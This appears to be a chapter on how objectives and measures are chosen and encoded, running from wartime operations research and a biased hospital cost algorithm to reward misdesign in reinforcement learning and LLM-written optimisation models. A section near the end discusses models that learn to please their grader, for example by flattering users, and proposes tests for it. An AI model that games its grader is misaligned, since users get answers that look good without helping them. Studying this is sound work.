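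Collecting objectives does not show how much each one matters. A complete list for Boston would have included teenagers' sleep, bus costs, childcare, siblings' timetables and after-school jobs, but the committee would still have had to decide how much disruption a given gain in sleep justified. Not every item can go into the final comparison, either. Bond and colleagues imagine a list of 30 objectives, of which 19 help people think of options, 8 help rule out bad ones and only 5 enter the formal analysis.

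However, leaving an objective off the list still makes a trade-off. Many encoded objectives are weighted sums, in which each objective's score counts in proportion to its weight. An objective that nobody mentioned has a weight of zero, so the optimiser will accept any loss on it for the smallest gain elsewhere. If its proper weight is 0.2, any guess between zero and 0.4 is closer than leaving it out. A closer weight does not guarantee a better plan, but people can see a rough weight and argue about it.

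Some researchers have tried to collect the priorities along with the objectives. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what an AI system should attend to when advising people on divisive matters such as abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser to follow in a given situation. About 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well. That is encouraging given how strongly Americans disagree on such matters. But people can feel well represented by a process that weighs their interests badly, and the study didn't require participants to give anything up.

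When people have to give something up, they tend to decide slowly. The kidney network listed both fairness and years of life as objectives early on, but it took years of argument to agree to use expected survival to set who comes first for one kidney in five.

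## Choosing the measure that stands for the objective

The kidney network wanted transplants to add years of life. Nobody can observe those years when a kidney becomes available, so the network's rule uses predicted survival. Most objectives need a measure like this to stand in for them, and everyone who works on the problem afterwards works on the measure. If it is poorly chosen, they can miss the objective even when they all agree on it.

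### Guns on merchant ships

Early in the Second World War, air attacks seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Britain gave some of the ships anti-aircraft guns and crews. The guns were expensive, other places needed them, and the crews had too little training to hit much. People argued for nearly a year about whether the guns were worth fitting. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, describe how an analysis of the attacks settled the matter. (This is George Kimball, not the A. W. Kimball who defined the Type III error.)

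The analysts first counted how often the gunners shot down the attacking plane. They did so in only about 4 per cent of attacks, which made the guns look like a waste of money. Politicians also counted planes. According to Hansard (1941), the parliamentary record, a member of Parliament asked in February 1941 how many aircraft merchant ships had destroyed. The minister replied that they had destroyed 26, probably destroyed 15 more and damaged 70, but neither man mentioned how many ships the guns had saved.

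But Britain had put the guns on the ships to protect the ships. The analysts therefore compared ships that fired back with ships that had no gun or did not use it. For level bombing attacks, firing back cut the chance of sinking from 25 per cent to 10, according to Naval Gazing's *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018), an article on a naval history site. The results for dive-bombing were similar. For every hundred ships under attack, the two measures give roughly this picture:

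| | Ship fires back | Ship does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Planes shot down | 4 | 0 |
| Ships sunk | 10 | 25 |

Fifteen more ships survive, nearly four for each plane shot down. Most of the benefit came from gunfire keeping planes at a distance and spoiling their aim, even though those planes got away. Morse and Kimball estimated that the guns would more than pay for themselves if they cut a ship's chance of sinking by a factor of more than 2, and they cut it by a factor of 2.5.

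The comparison probably makes the guns look somewhat more effective than they were. A crew taken by surprise might not have fired, and a surprised ship was an easier target anyway. Someone deciding whether to buy guns would want to compare all the ships that had them with all those that did not. Better records could have corrected this weakness in the data, but no number of records about planes shot down would have shown whether the guns were worth buying.

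The opposite mistake happened with torpedo nets, which some Atlantic merchant ships carried on booms. A net stopped about 85 per cent of German electric torpedoes and 20 per cent of air-propelled ones. U-boats carried the two kinds in a ratio of about 60 to 40, so a net stopped 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 20 = 59 per cent of the torpedoes that hit it. It covered three-quarters of the ship, which reduced the protection to 44 per cent. That seemed a strong case for nets, and about 600 ships got them.

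Morse and Kimball then report that, at sea, U-boats torpedoed only 25 of the ships with nets, and at least 12 of those did not have their nets out at the time. The nets saved the equivalent of three or four ships with their cargoes, but fitting them had cost about twice what those were worth. The nets also slowed the ships. The 44 per cent may have been a fair estimate of how well a net worked, but the navy needed to know how many ships the nets would save for the money.

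The right measure sometimes differs from the wrong one only in what the analyst divides by. U-boats sank a smaller share of the ships crossing the ocean when those ships sailed in larger convoys. Large convoys seemed to offer no protection when losses were counted per attack, because U-boats sank about as many ships per attack from large convoys as from small ones. But an attack that sinks three ships takes 10 per cent of a convoy of 30 and only 5 per cent of a convoy of 60, and a large convoy was hardly easier to find than a small one.

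### The criterion problem

After the war, economists at RAND, including Charles Hitch, the head of its economics division, named the difficulty of choosing such tests the "criterion problem". An analyst can seldom measure a high-level aim such as national security, and has to use a lower-level measure, such as damage to enemy factories. A better score on that measure may do nothing for the higher aim, or may harm it. Hitch and his colleague Roland McKean concluded in 1960 that no criterion suits every purpose, because the right one depends on the decision maker's options, what is already fixed, and what is measurable.

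RAND's own Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis, completed in 1950, had shown them the problem. Edwin Paxson's team wanted to use mathematics to choose the Air Force's next nuclear bomber. The team assumed a fixed budget and a fixed stock of fissile material, and looked for the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in a first strike. According to Watts, the study covered at least 400,000 combinations and scored them by three ratios: damage for a given cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per crew lost. Turboprop bombers scored best because they were cheap and just good enough to reach the Soviet Union's main industries once.

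The Air Force was already buying jets and rejected the advice. Its staff objected, among other things, that a score based on a single strike gave no credit for bombers that returned and could fly again. They expected jets to do better over several strikes. The score also left out other ways the country might want to use the force, such as a limited strike to persuade Moscow to halt an invasion.

Hitch and McKean later pointed out that ratios can hide the size of what someone gains or spends. For example, a force that bombed one undefended warehouse and lost nobody would have an infinite score for damage per crew lost.

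Watts thinks the Air Force was right and cites the B-52 jet bomber, which is still in service. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody built the turboprops to compare with the jets. The study also assumed a tight defence budget, an assumption the Korean War soon made obsolete. A better measure would not have predicted the war, but the team could have seen in 1950 that surviving bombers had value.

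RAND's 1948 study of air defence avoided this trap by starting from the higher aim of preventing a major war. A defence that stopped 90 per cent of bombers would have far outperformed the guns on merchant ships, which were worth having even though they shot down only 4 per cent of planes. But one atomic bomb could destroy a city, so the remaining 10 per cent of bombers would still have brought catastrophe. Judging by the share of planes shot down could therefore make the guns look useless and an inadequate air defence look successful. The study concluded that money spent on first-class intelligence would protect the United States better than the same money spent on any defence system its researchers could think of.

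Analysts also commonly compared weapons by their cost per enemy plane or vessel destroyed. *Inadequacy of Cost Per “Kill” as Measure of Effectiveness*, a 1957 paper in *Operations Research*, used a mathematical model to show that this measure can mislead when the parts of a defence affect one another. Suppose ten bombers approach a city whose guns hit half of them. If the city buys an outer line of guns that shoots down four, six reach the inner guns and three get through. If it instead buys searchlights that raise the inner guns' success rate to 90 per cent, only one gets through. Yet the searchlights' cost per kill is infinite, because they don't shoot anything down themselves.

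The same problem arises when a defence deters the enemy. Morse and Kimball describe an Allied air patrol that used magnetic detectors to find submerged U-boats in the Strait of Gibraltar. After the patrol had led to three sinkings, no U-boat tried to pass for more than six months. The patrol was doing what the Allies wanted, but its cost per kill rose with every flight.

Knowing that measures can be badly chosen does little to prevent it. Hetzler (1969), in *The Application of Operations Analysis to Weapon Systems Development*, a report for the US Naval Ordnance Laboratory, warns at length against bad measures, but then evaluates a submarine barrier by average cost per kill, although the barrier's mission is to stop enemy submarines from crossing. The report does calculate the risk to the patrolling submarine separately. Raisbeck (1979), in *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains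 Operational Analysis*, collects examples of inept measures, most of them his own, and concludes that he had erred more often by putting too little effort into the choice than too much.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one widely used product. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without giving it the patient's race.

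The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare the software's scores with what care had cost and with how ill the patients were. At a given score, Black and White patients went on to cost about the same, so a developer who tested the software against its own label, cost, would have found little wrong. But at the same score Black patients were considerably sicker. Among patients at the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score.

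This happened because the health system spent about 1,800 dollars a year less on Black patients than on other patients with the same number of chronic conditions. People who find it harder to see a doctor, or who trust doctors less, get less care and so cost less. The software predicted this lower spending correctly, but the hospital took it to mean lower need.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a referral rule that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically referred patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

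They also trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the model's top 3 per cent when it predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The change made the model worse at finding expensive patients, but not dramatically, as the top group's share of all spending fell from 16.5 to 12.1 per cent.

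The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new score that combined predictions of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The test used past records, so it does not show whether any patient became healthier.

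In October 2019 New York State asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the software, to stop using it unless the company could show that the software was not discriminatory. A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services requires hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify health care decision tools whose inputs include characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Inspecting the inputs would not have revealed the fault in UnitedHealth's software, because the problem was the quantity it predicted.

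*Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives* (Quade, 1981) lists using inputs to measure outputs among the common errors in choosing a measure, such as judging primary schools by their spending per pupil. Medical spending is likewise an input to health. It is also easy to find in the records, which is probably why developers keep choosing it as a measure.

The contracts covering the patients in the study gave the hospital a financial interest in keeping costs down. But total cost is a doubtful label even for the objective of saving money, because the programme cannot save the cost of care that patients would need anyway. The researchers tried a label made up only of avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, and it too selected more Black patients than total cost did.

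### Construct validity

In psychology and other social sciences, a construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, poverty or need for care. A measure has construct validity if it tracks the construct it stands for. A system can predict a measure accurately even when the measure lacks construct validity. The health software predicted spending accurately, but spending was a poor measure of need.

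People can check a measure's validity without a formula. They can ask who would score high despite having little of the construct, and who would score low despite having a lot of it. If cost is used to measure illness, a fairly healthy patient awaiting an expensive routine operation would score too high, and a sick patient who cannot get an appointment would score too low. People can also ask whether the measure means the same thing in every group, and whether it agrees with evidence collected in some other way. Asking these last two questions exposed the flaw in the cost label.

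The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. Claims records include only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, so a patient who never sees a doctor still looks healthier than they are. The new label therefore probably reduced the error without removing it.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader criticism of systems that use predictions about people to make decisions about them. One of its seven objections is that what the system predicts often differs from what the decision maker cares about. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether that person will commit a crime, but the available data record arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop.

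They also object that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. A hospital wants to give places to the patients whom the programme would help most. A patient with a very advanced illness may have many chronic conditions and high costs, yet gain little from extra appointments. To measure benefit, the hospital would have to compare patients who had a place with similar patients who did not, preferably after assigning places at random. Quade describes the same difficulty with a scheme to train computer operators. The share of trainees who get jobs is easy to measure, but it does not show how many would have found equally good work without the course.

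Wang, Kapoor and colleagues think such flaws are so common that nobody should presume these systems are legitimate. The health case partly supports this view, since the software was in wide use before outsiders found the fault. But it also shows that a mismatch is sometimes easy to reduce, because changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected. Rejecting the prediction also does not always remove the measure, since a judge without software still sees the defendant's arrest record.

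### Testing a measure by its cheapest route

Most of these faults were visible to anyone who went back to the purpose and asked how the measure could come apart from it. An analyst or developer can do this in four steps before building anything:

1. State the objective without mentioning the measure.
2. Name the cheapest way to improve the measure, however silly.
3. Ask whether the person who holds the objective would welcome that.
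4. Compare the main options again under a second measure.

The first step is harder than it sounds, because people get used to a measure and start to describe their aim in its terms. "Reduce the cost of high-risk patients" fails this step because it defines the aim by cost, which is the measure. An aim that passes is "help the patients who would otherwise get much sicker."

Hetzler gives a good example of the second and third steps. Britain depended on imports by sea. If its wartime objective had been to lose as few merchant ships as possible, the easiest way to achieve it would have been to keep every ship in port, and the country would have starved. Quade gives two more examples, one of them from Albert Wohlstetter, who led the air bases study.

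| Measure | Cheapest way to improve it | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant ships lost | Keep them all in port | No supplies arrive |
| Donated blood thrown away | Keep almost none at hospitals | Patients go without blood |
| Share of speeding drivers caught | Hide the patrol car | Drivers do not slow down |

A revised measure needs the same test. Hetzler rejects judging convoy escorts by the number of submarines they sink, since they could sink many while others destroyed the merchant fleet. Hetzler suggests that the percentage of crossings completed without a sinking might be better. But one could raise that percentage by making every ship travel in a heavily guarded convoy, which moves at the speed of its slowest ship. A ship that could do 16 knots but has to sail at 8 delivers half as much cargo in the same time, even if it is never attacked. Cargo delivered over the whole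 war would be a better measure, though harder to estimate.

The second step changes slightly when the measure is a training label such as a patient's medical costs, because nobody is trying to raise them. The developer can instead ask how a person could most easily get a high value without being the kind of person the system is looking for. The developer can ask a similar question about user ratings, since an answer can get a high rating by flattering the user.

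Asking for the easiest way to improve a measure exposes measures that someone could improve without serving the objective. The question would probably not have saved the merchant ships' guns, because the obvious way to shoot down more planes was to train the gunners better, which the Admiralty would have welcomed. Counting planes shot down left out most of what the guns achieved, and this became clear only from the second measure, ships sunk.

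A second measure is most useful if it is likely to fail in different circumstances from the first. In a study of damage to British cruisers, bombs caused more than half of the casualties, so a count of casualties alone would suggest protecting ships mainly against bombs. The analysts also counted the months each cruiser was out of service, treating a sunk cruiser as 36 months. By that measure, a torpedo casualty was about three times as serious as a bomb casualty. They then found that most of the cruisers sunk by bombing were sunk by near misses that burst underwater. Morse and Kimball report the conclusion that new cruisers should have better underwater protection, even if that meant less armour above the waterline.

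If both measures favour the same option, the choice between them hardly matters. If they disagree, analysts can show decision makers both figures rather than combine them in one weighted score. Quade warns that the weights in such a score tend to be the analyst's own judgement of what matters, which the decision makers may never notice. New York's blood programme instead kept the availability of blood at its existing level and looked for ways to reduce waste within that limit. In the first test, the share of blood that went out of date fell from 20 to 4 per cent, and the average hospital's weekly deliveries fell from 7.8 to 4.2. If the analysts had considered waste alone, they could have reduced it further by letting hospitals run short.

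Analysts described most of these cases after the fault had been found, so the cases do not show how often the four steps would catch a fault in advance. The steps also depend on the imagination of whoever carries them out, so it helps if someone who did not choose the measure does the second step.

### Whether an imperfect measure will do

Every measure is imperfect, but a project has to use one. Fire departments want to save lives and property, but when analysts helped Wilmington, Delaware, plan its fire service, nobody knew exactly how deaths and property losses depended on where the fire engines were. The analysts used travel time instead, which Quade considers a good substitute. But a department could lower its average travel time by moving engines to the busiest districts and leaving outlying houses with a long wait, so the analysts also looked at travel times to individual places and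 at the workload of each fire company.

As the algebra of formulation loss showed, an imperfection in a measure matters only when it changes which option ranks first. Suppose a health system spends 3,000 dollars a year per chronic condition on patients who can easily see a doctor, and 2,000 dollars on those who cannot. A patient with four conditions and easy access costs 12,000 dollars, and one with five conditions and poor access costs 10,000. Ranking them by cost puts the healthier patient first. If the system spent 2,000 dollars per condition on everybody, cost would understate the expense of good care for both patients but still rank them correctly. A small error that affects one group can therefore do more damage to a measure than a larger error that affects everyone.

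It also helps to decide in advance how large a difference in the measure must be before it favours one option. Morse and Kimball suggest that analysts comparing very different tactics treat two options as equal unless their results differ by a factor of about three. They use rough estimates of this kind to compare the ways Britain could use its aircraft against U-boats in late 1942, measuring each by the number of merchant ships saved.

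| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Escort only convoys under threat | About 30 |
| Escort all convoys | About 3 |
| Patrol the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Bomb U-boat bases | About 1 |

Each figure depends on a chain of assumptions. For example, the bombing raids on the bases sank no submarines, but they delayed repairs, and the Germans lost about 15 submarine-months as a result. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved 15 × 0.8 = 12 ships over some 1,100 flights. Any of these numbers could easily be off by half. The estimates were still good enough to show that the first available aircraft should go to convoys under threat, but not to choose between patrolling the Bay and escorting every convoy.

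## Writing the objective for a machine and checking it

Morse and Kimball's rough figures were good enough because people read them and used their own judgement. A machine has only the objective someone wrote for it. The writer can leave out something people care about or badly encode something everyone had agreed on, and these two faults need different checks.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

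In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed how much harm an incomplete objective can do. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but resources are limited and the encoded objective includes only some of those attributes. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because any remaining amount could be converted into slightly more of an included one.

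That need not be a disaster. A second theorem gives the conditions under which it becomes one:

- True value rises with every attribute, and the encoded objective rises with every attribute it mentions.
- Raising any attribute uses up some of the shared resources.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

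Optimisation can then push true value below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Suppose there are 12 units to split among attributes a, b and c. The true value is √a + √b + √c, but the encoded objective is only √a + √b. Attribute c is like savings, which may be able to turn into debt. Each unit of debt lowers the true value by 1.

| State | a | b | c | Encoded objective | True value |
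|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lopsided start | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| Balanced split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Optimised, c cannot go below 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Optimised, c can fall to −12 | 12 | 12 | −12 | 6.93 | −5.07 |

An optimiser that begins at the lopsided start does some good at first, because a and b are short of resources. After the balanced split, the encoded score keeps rising while the true value falls, so the turning point can't be detected from the score alone. Lowering c from zero to −1 adds 0.20 to the score, but the loss of c takes 1 off the true value. The encoded objective is the same in the last two rows, but the formulation loss is 1.10 in one and 11.07 in the other. A developer who knows that the objective omits something should therefore also ask how far the omitted quantity could fall.

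Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When they simulated an optimiser that pursued only two of these goals, total value eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two they chose.

The theorem describes the eventual result of unlimited optimisation but does not show how soon the harm begins. It also assumes that attributes compete for resources. Omitting an attribute may do little damage if it tends to improve along with an included one.

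The model has two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the score is a real gain, but this is hard to do for attributes that nobody has listed. The other is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals, so that it always covers the attributes where another unit would currently add most. At the lopsided start, adding a unit to a or b is worth about three times as much as adding one to c, so an objective that covers only a and b is a good one. Past the balanced split, adding a unit to c is worth the most, so c has to go back into the objective. Revising the objective works only if the optimiser does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

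*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to objectives that cover everything people care about, and finds conditions under which such an objective can still be catastrophic. It does not show how likely a developer is to write one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows one way a developer could do so, by giving a small reward for a step towards the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes 100 moves each time, an average of 1 point per move. If waiting at a halfway point earns 5 points per move, the highest-scoring policy is to wait there for ever, even though the halfway reward is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal.

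### Rewards that score a crash above staying parked

Researchers make mistakes of this kind in practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars, and examines ten of them closely, mostly by writing to their authors. At least 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that the researchers thought would help, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Shaping can make learning faster, but a penalty for changing lanes, which one paper used, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues repeat the textbook advice to reward outcomes and let the system find out how to achieve them.

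They also developed eight sanity checks that a developer can apply to a reward function without training anything, or with very little training.

| Check | What it looks for | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of a result | A penalty for changing lanes |
| Order of preference | Two outcomes that people would rank the other way round | A crash scores above staying parked |
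| Tolerance of risk | More risk than people would accept | One crash per kilometre is good enough |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns reward | Circling to collect points for progress |
| Missing attributes | A result people care about that has no effect on the score | Passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attributes | One result counted twice | Crash penalties and repair bills both cover damage to the car |
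| Trial and error | A reward tuned until the trained car looked right | All eight teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the task | Nine of the ten papers studied closely |

If a reward function fails any of the first four checks, it has a fault. A failure on any of the others is a warning.

The second and third checks need only arithmetic. One of the ten papers introduced CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use. Its reward function gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each kilometre per hour of added speed. It takes off 2 points if the car ends up wholly in the wrong lane, and 0.00002 points if the car is a complete wreck. Knox and colleagues compared three versions of a one-kilometre trip:

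- **Stay parked:** 0 points.
- **Crash halfway at 60 kilometres per hour:** 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501 points.
- **Arrive safely:** 1,000 + 3 = 1,003 points.

Anyone would rather leave the car parked than have it crash, but the reward function ranks the crash higher. It penalizes a crash only as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Of the nine reward functions that allowed this comparison, seven ranked the crash higher, although one of the seven was for a racing game, where a crash matters less.

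A developer might respond by raising the penalty for a wreck to 600 points. The crash would then score −99, and the reward function would pass the check. But a car that crashed ten times for every safe arrival would earn 1,003 − 990 = 13 points over those eleven trips, which is still more than it would earn by staying parked. The penalty would have to be about 100 million points (100,000 × 1,003, plus 501) for parking to score higher whenever a car crashes more than once per 100,000 safe trips.

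The two reward functions that correctly ranked the outcomes failed this test of risk. One scored driving and parking equally when the car crashed about once per kilometre, and the other when it crashed once every 110 metres. None of the nine required a lower crash rate than the researchers estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

One objection is that a car facing a huge penalty may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well or gradually raising the penalty to its proper level during training. The papers also describe old research projects, so the counts are weak evidence about the cars that companies now put on the road. Still, apparently few of these teams had done the arithmetic, which takes a few minutes.

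### Trial and error on a small grid

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment using a task that is simpler than driving and has a known objective. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning had an hour to write a reward function for an agent that moves around a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for it to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry.

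Participants only had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct answer, which follows directly from the aim, is to give 1 point whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available learning algorithm could learn from that reward. Even so, 97 per cent of participants added something to guide the agent, and 53 per cent submitted a reward function whose best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of food and water.

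Most of them had rated how good each state was. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for the reverse and −1 for being both. This ranks the states sensibly, but the algorithm adds up points over the whole episode, so the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Walking to the food risks becoming thirsty as well as hungry, which loses a point at every step. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

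Tuning by trial and error caused a different problem, because a reward function that produces good behaviour in one trial may owe its success to the settings of the learning algorithm. Of 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy arrangements, 15 had discarded another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. With one of these algorithms, one participant's early attempt scored about 138,000 and the version they submitted scored about 1,000. Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 reward functions by computer. When they changed a single setting of the learning algorithm, the new ranking of the reward functions was almost unrelated to the old one.

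Nearly all the participants were students, and the study used only one task. But the task was far easier than most real ones, and the researchers had told everyone the true objective, so all the errors were in encoding it. A developer who also has to work out what people want could get that wrong too.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If people write rewards this badly, a machine should perhaps not take them literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a system should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind and make sure it works in those, but it may be no guide to what they want in a situation they never considered.

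The method starts with a set of candidate true rewards. For each candidate, it calculates how likely a designer with that aim would have been to write the reward they did write, given the training environment. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a probability for each candidate. The system then chooses a plan that is safe under the candidates that remain plausible. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, such as choosing the plan with the best worst case.

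Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot in a park that has paths and grass but no flower beds. The written reward takes off 1 point per metre and, because the park had no flower beds, does not mention them. The robot now works in a garden, where it can cross a flower bed in 2 metres or go round it in 10. Under the written reward, crossing scores higher. But the true penalty for crossing a bed might be 0, 5 or 50 points, and the written reward doesn't show which, because all three would have produced the same behaviour in the park. The robot could lose 52 points by crossing and would lose 10 by going round, so a cautious robot goes round.

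If the training park had contained flower beds, leaving them out of the reward would suggest that they did not matter. A designer who cared about the beds would have seen the robot trample them and added a penalty.

Booth and colleagues' results partly support this approach. In their study, 83 per cent of the reward functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent worked when they were in opposite corners, as expected if people write rewards with easy cases in mind. However, 17 per cent failed even in the easy cases, and a method that assumes the designer got the training cases right would lead to wrong conclusions from those functions.

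The method has two other limits. First, the true reward has to be among the candidates, and a robot whose sensors cannot tell flowers from grass cannot consider a reward that treats them differently. Mitroff and Featheringham had the same difficulty with their list of representations. Second, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will make long detours around harmless things.

### When training favours the grader

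Inverse reward design depends on the system trying to infer what its designer meant. Ordinary training can discourage this. Developers train language models on tasks where a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each answer. A model could learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever the grader scores highly. Both usually lead to the same answer, so good behaviour does not show which one the model has learned.

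Answers can score well without helping users, as in the experiment mentioned earlier where human feedback made systems more convincing but no more accurate. A developer could test for this by teaching a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users prefer another. If the grader rewarded short answers and users preferred long ones, the length of the model's answers would show which it was following. Repeating the test on versions saved at different stages of training would show whether training was moving the model towards what the grader rewards.

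Developers should not rely on clear instructions to make up for a badly designed grader. A model could understand what its users want and still produce what the grader rewards, so the grader needs checking as carefully as the instructions.

### Errors in optimisation models written by AI

When a language model formulates a planning problem, it writes out the objective and constraints in a program, which is easier to inspect than a trained model. People usually still test the program by checking whether it produces the right answer, but a wrong program can pass that test. Suppose a company must open exactly two depots, but the program allows at most two. While demand is high, the cheapest plan uses two depots anyway, so the answer is correct. When demand falls, the program's plan uses only one, which breaks the company's requirement.

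*OptArgus*, the catalogue of modelling errors mentioned earlier, measures how often this happens. Thirteen language models each formulated 484 problems, and experts in operations research checked all 6,292 results. Up to 31.1 per cent of the formulations that gave the right answer still contained an error, depending on the model.

The catalogue lists 83 types of error in four families. A single formulation can have errors from more than one.

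| Family | Types | Formulations affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 18 | 92 | Maximising a cost |
| Variables | 18 | 1,126 | Allowing half a lorry |
| Constraints | 31 | 571 | "At most two" for "exactly two" |
| Implementation | 16 | 675 | A rule in the mathematics that is missing from the code |

Objective errors are rare here, probably because textbook-style problems state what to maximise. But in OR-License, where models worked from real clients' documents, most of the strongest model's errors were in the objective and the handling of uncertainty. The answer keys are not always reliable either. *ORThought* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) warns that existing collections of test problems contain many labelling errors and incomplete descriptions.

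Errors also tend to affect only part of a formulation. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective*, examined 100 wrong formulations by a small language model and found that on average only a third of the variables, constraints and objectives were wrong. The model often had trouble determining whether a variable had to be a whole number. It therefore helps reviewers to check a formulation one part at a time, starting with the variables.

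OptArgus automates such a review by giving each family of errors to a separate AI agent. It raised false alarms on 15 per cent of 484 formulations that experts had confirmed as correct, compared with 52 per cent for a single agent doing the whole job. On formulations with one planted error, its first diagnosis was the exact error type 40 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the single agent. It is a useful assistant, but it treats the written description as correct, so it can't find errors there.

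### Repairing a model from users' corrections

People who use a planning system often know rules that nobody wrote down, and they reveal these rules when they change the system's recommendations. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses these changes to repair the problem formulation.

Their introductory example is a factory that makes motors and assembles machines. A motor earns 2 and uses 2 units of production capacity, while a machine earns 5 and uses 3. The factory has 10 units of capacity and can handle at most 4 items in total. The program's solution is three machines and no motors, which earns 15. But the program lacks the rule that every machine needs a motor, so the planner changes the plan to two of each, which earns 14.

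The correction shows that something is wrong, but not what. At least three fixes would make the planner's choice the best one, and they would lead to different recommendations if the factory doubled both of its limits.

| Repair | Best plan now | Best plan with doubled limits |
|---|---|---|
| Every machine needs a motor | 2 motors, 2 machines | 4 motors, 4 machines |
| Make at most two machines | 2 motors, 2 machines | 6 motors, 2 machines |
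| A machine earns 3 instead of 5 | 2 motors, 2 machines | 4 of each, tied with 1 motor and 6 machines |

More corrections would rule out some repairs, but in a large model many would remain. TACIT therefore uses a language model to suggest plausible rules, based on general knowledge such as the fact that machines need motors. An optimiser works out the numbers in each rule and tests whether the repaired program would rank the planners' versions above the original recommendations. The process also runs in reverse. The optimiser finds a mathematical rule that separates accepted plans from rejected ones, and the language model tries to interpret it.

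Bouscary and colleagues tested TACIT on 38 faulty formulations of nine kinds of problem. It recovered a formulation that led to the same decisions as the true one in 30 of the 38 cases (78.9 per cent). The best alternative method did so in 23 (60.5 per cent).

The researchers knew the true formulation in each case because they had created the faults themselves. The method also mostly assumes that users' corrections are the best possible plans. Real planners have habits and favourites, and a system that learns from them may turn a habit into a rule. This makes it important that people can read TACIT's repairs, so that someone can look at "make at most two machines" and ask whether there is any reason for it. Corrections come only from people who can change the plan, so the hospital would not have learned through this method about patients who could not get there.

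### Specifications for coding agents

Software developers increasingly write a specification in ordinary language and have an AI agent write the code. If the specification calls for a "fast" search, a colleague would probably ask how fast, but an agent may choose a speed without asking. One developer said the agent is "making a decision even if I don't".

That developer was one of 15 whom Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, interviewed about writing specifications. The researchers also scored the specifications in 114 public software projects, using an international standard for software requirements and the guidance that comes with specification tools. From the best ones they drew 40 practices, and a majority of the 15 developers endorsed every one. Among them are:

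- Give a number and the conditions under which it applies. One project promised results within 5 seconds for networks of up to 500 devices.
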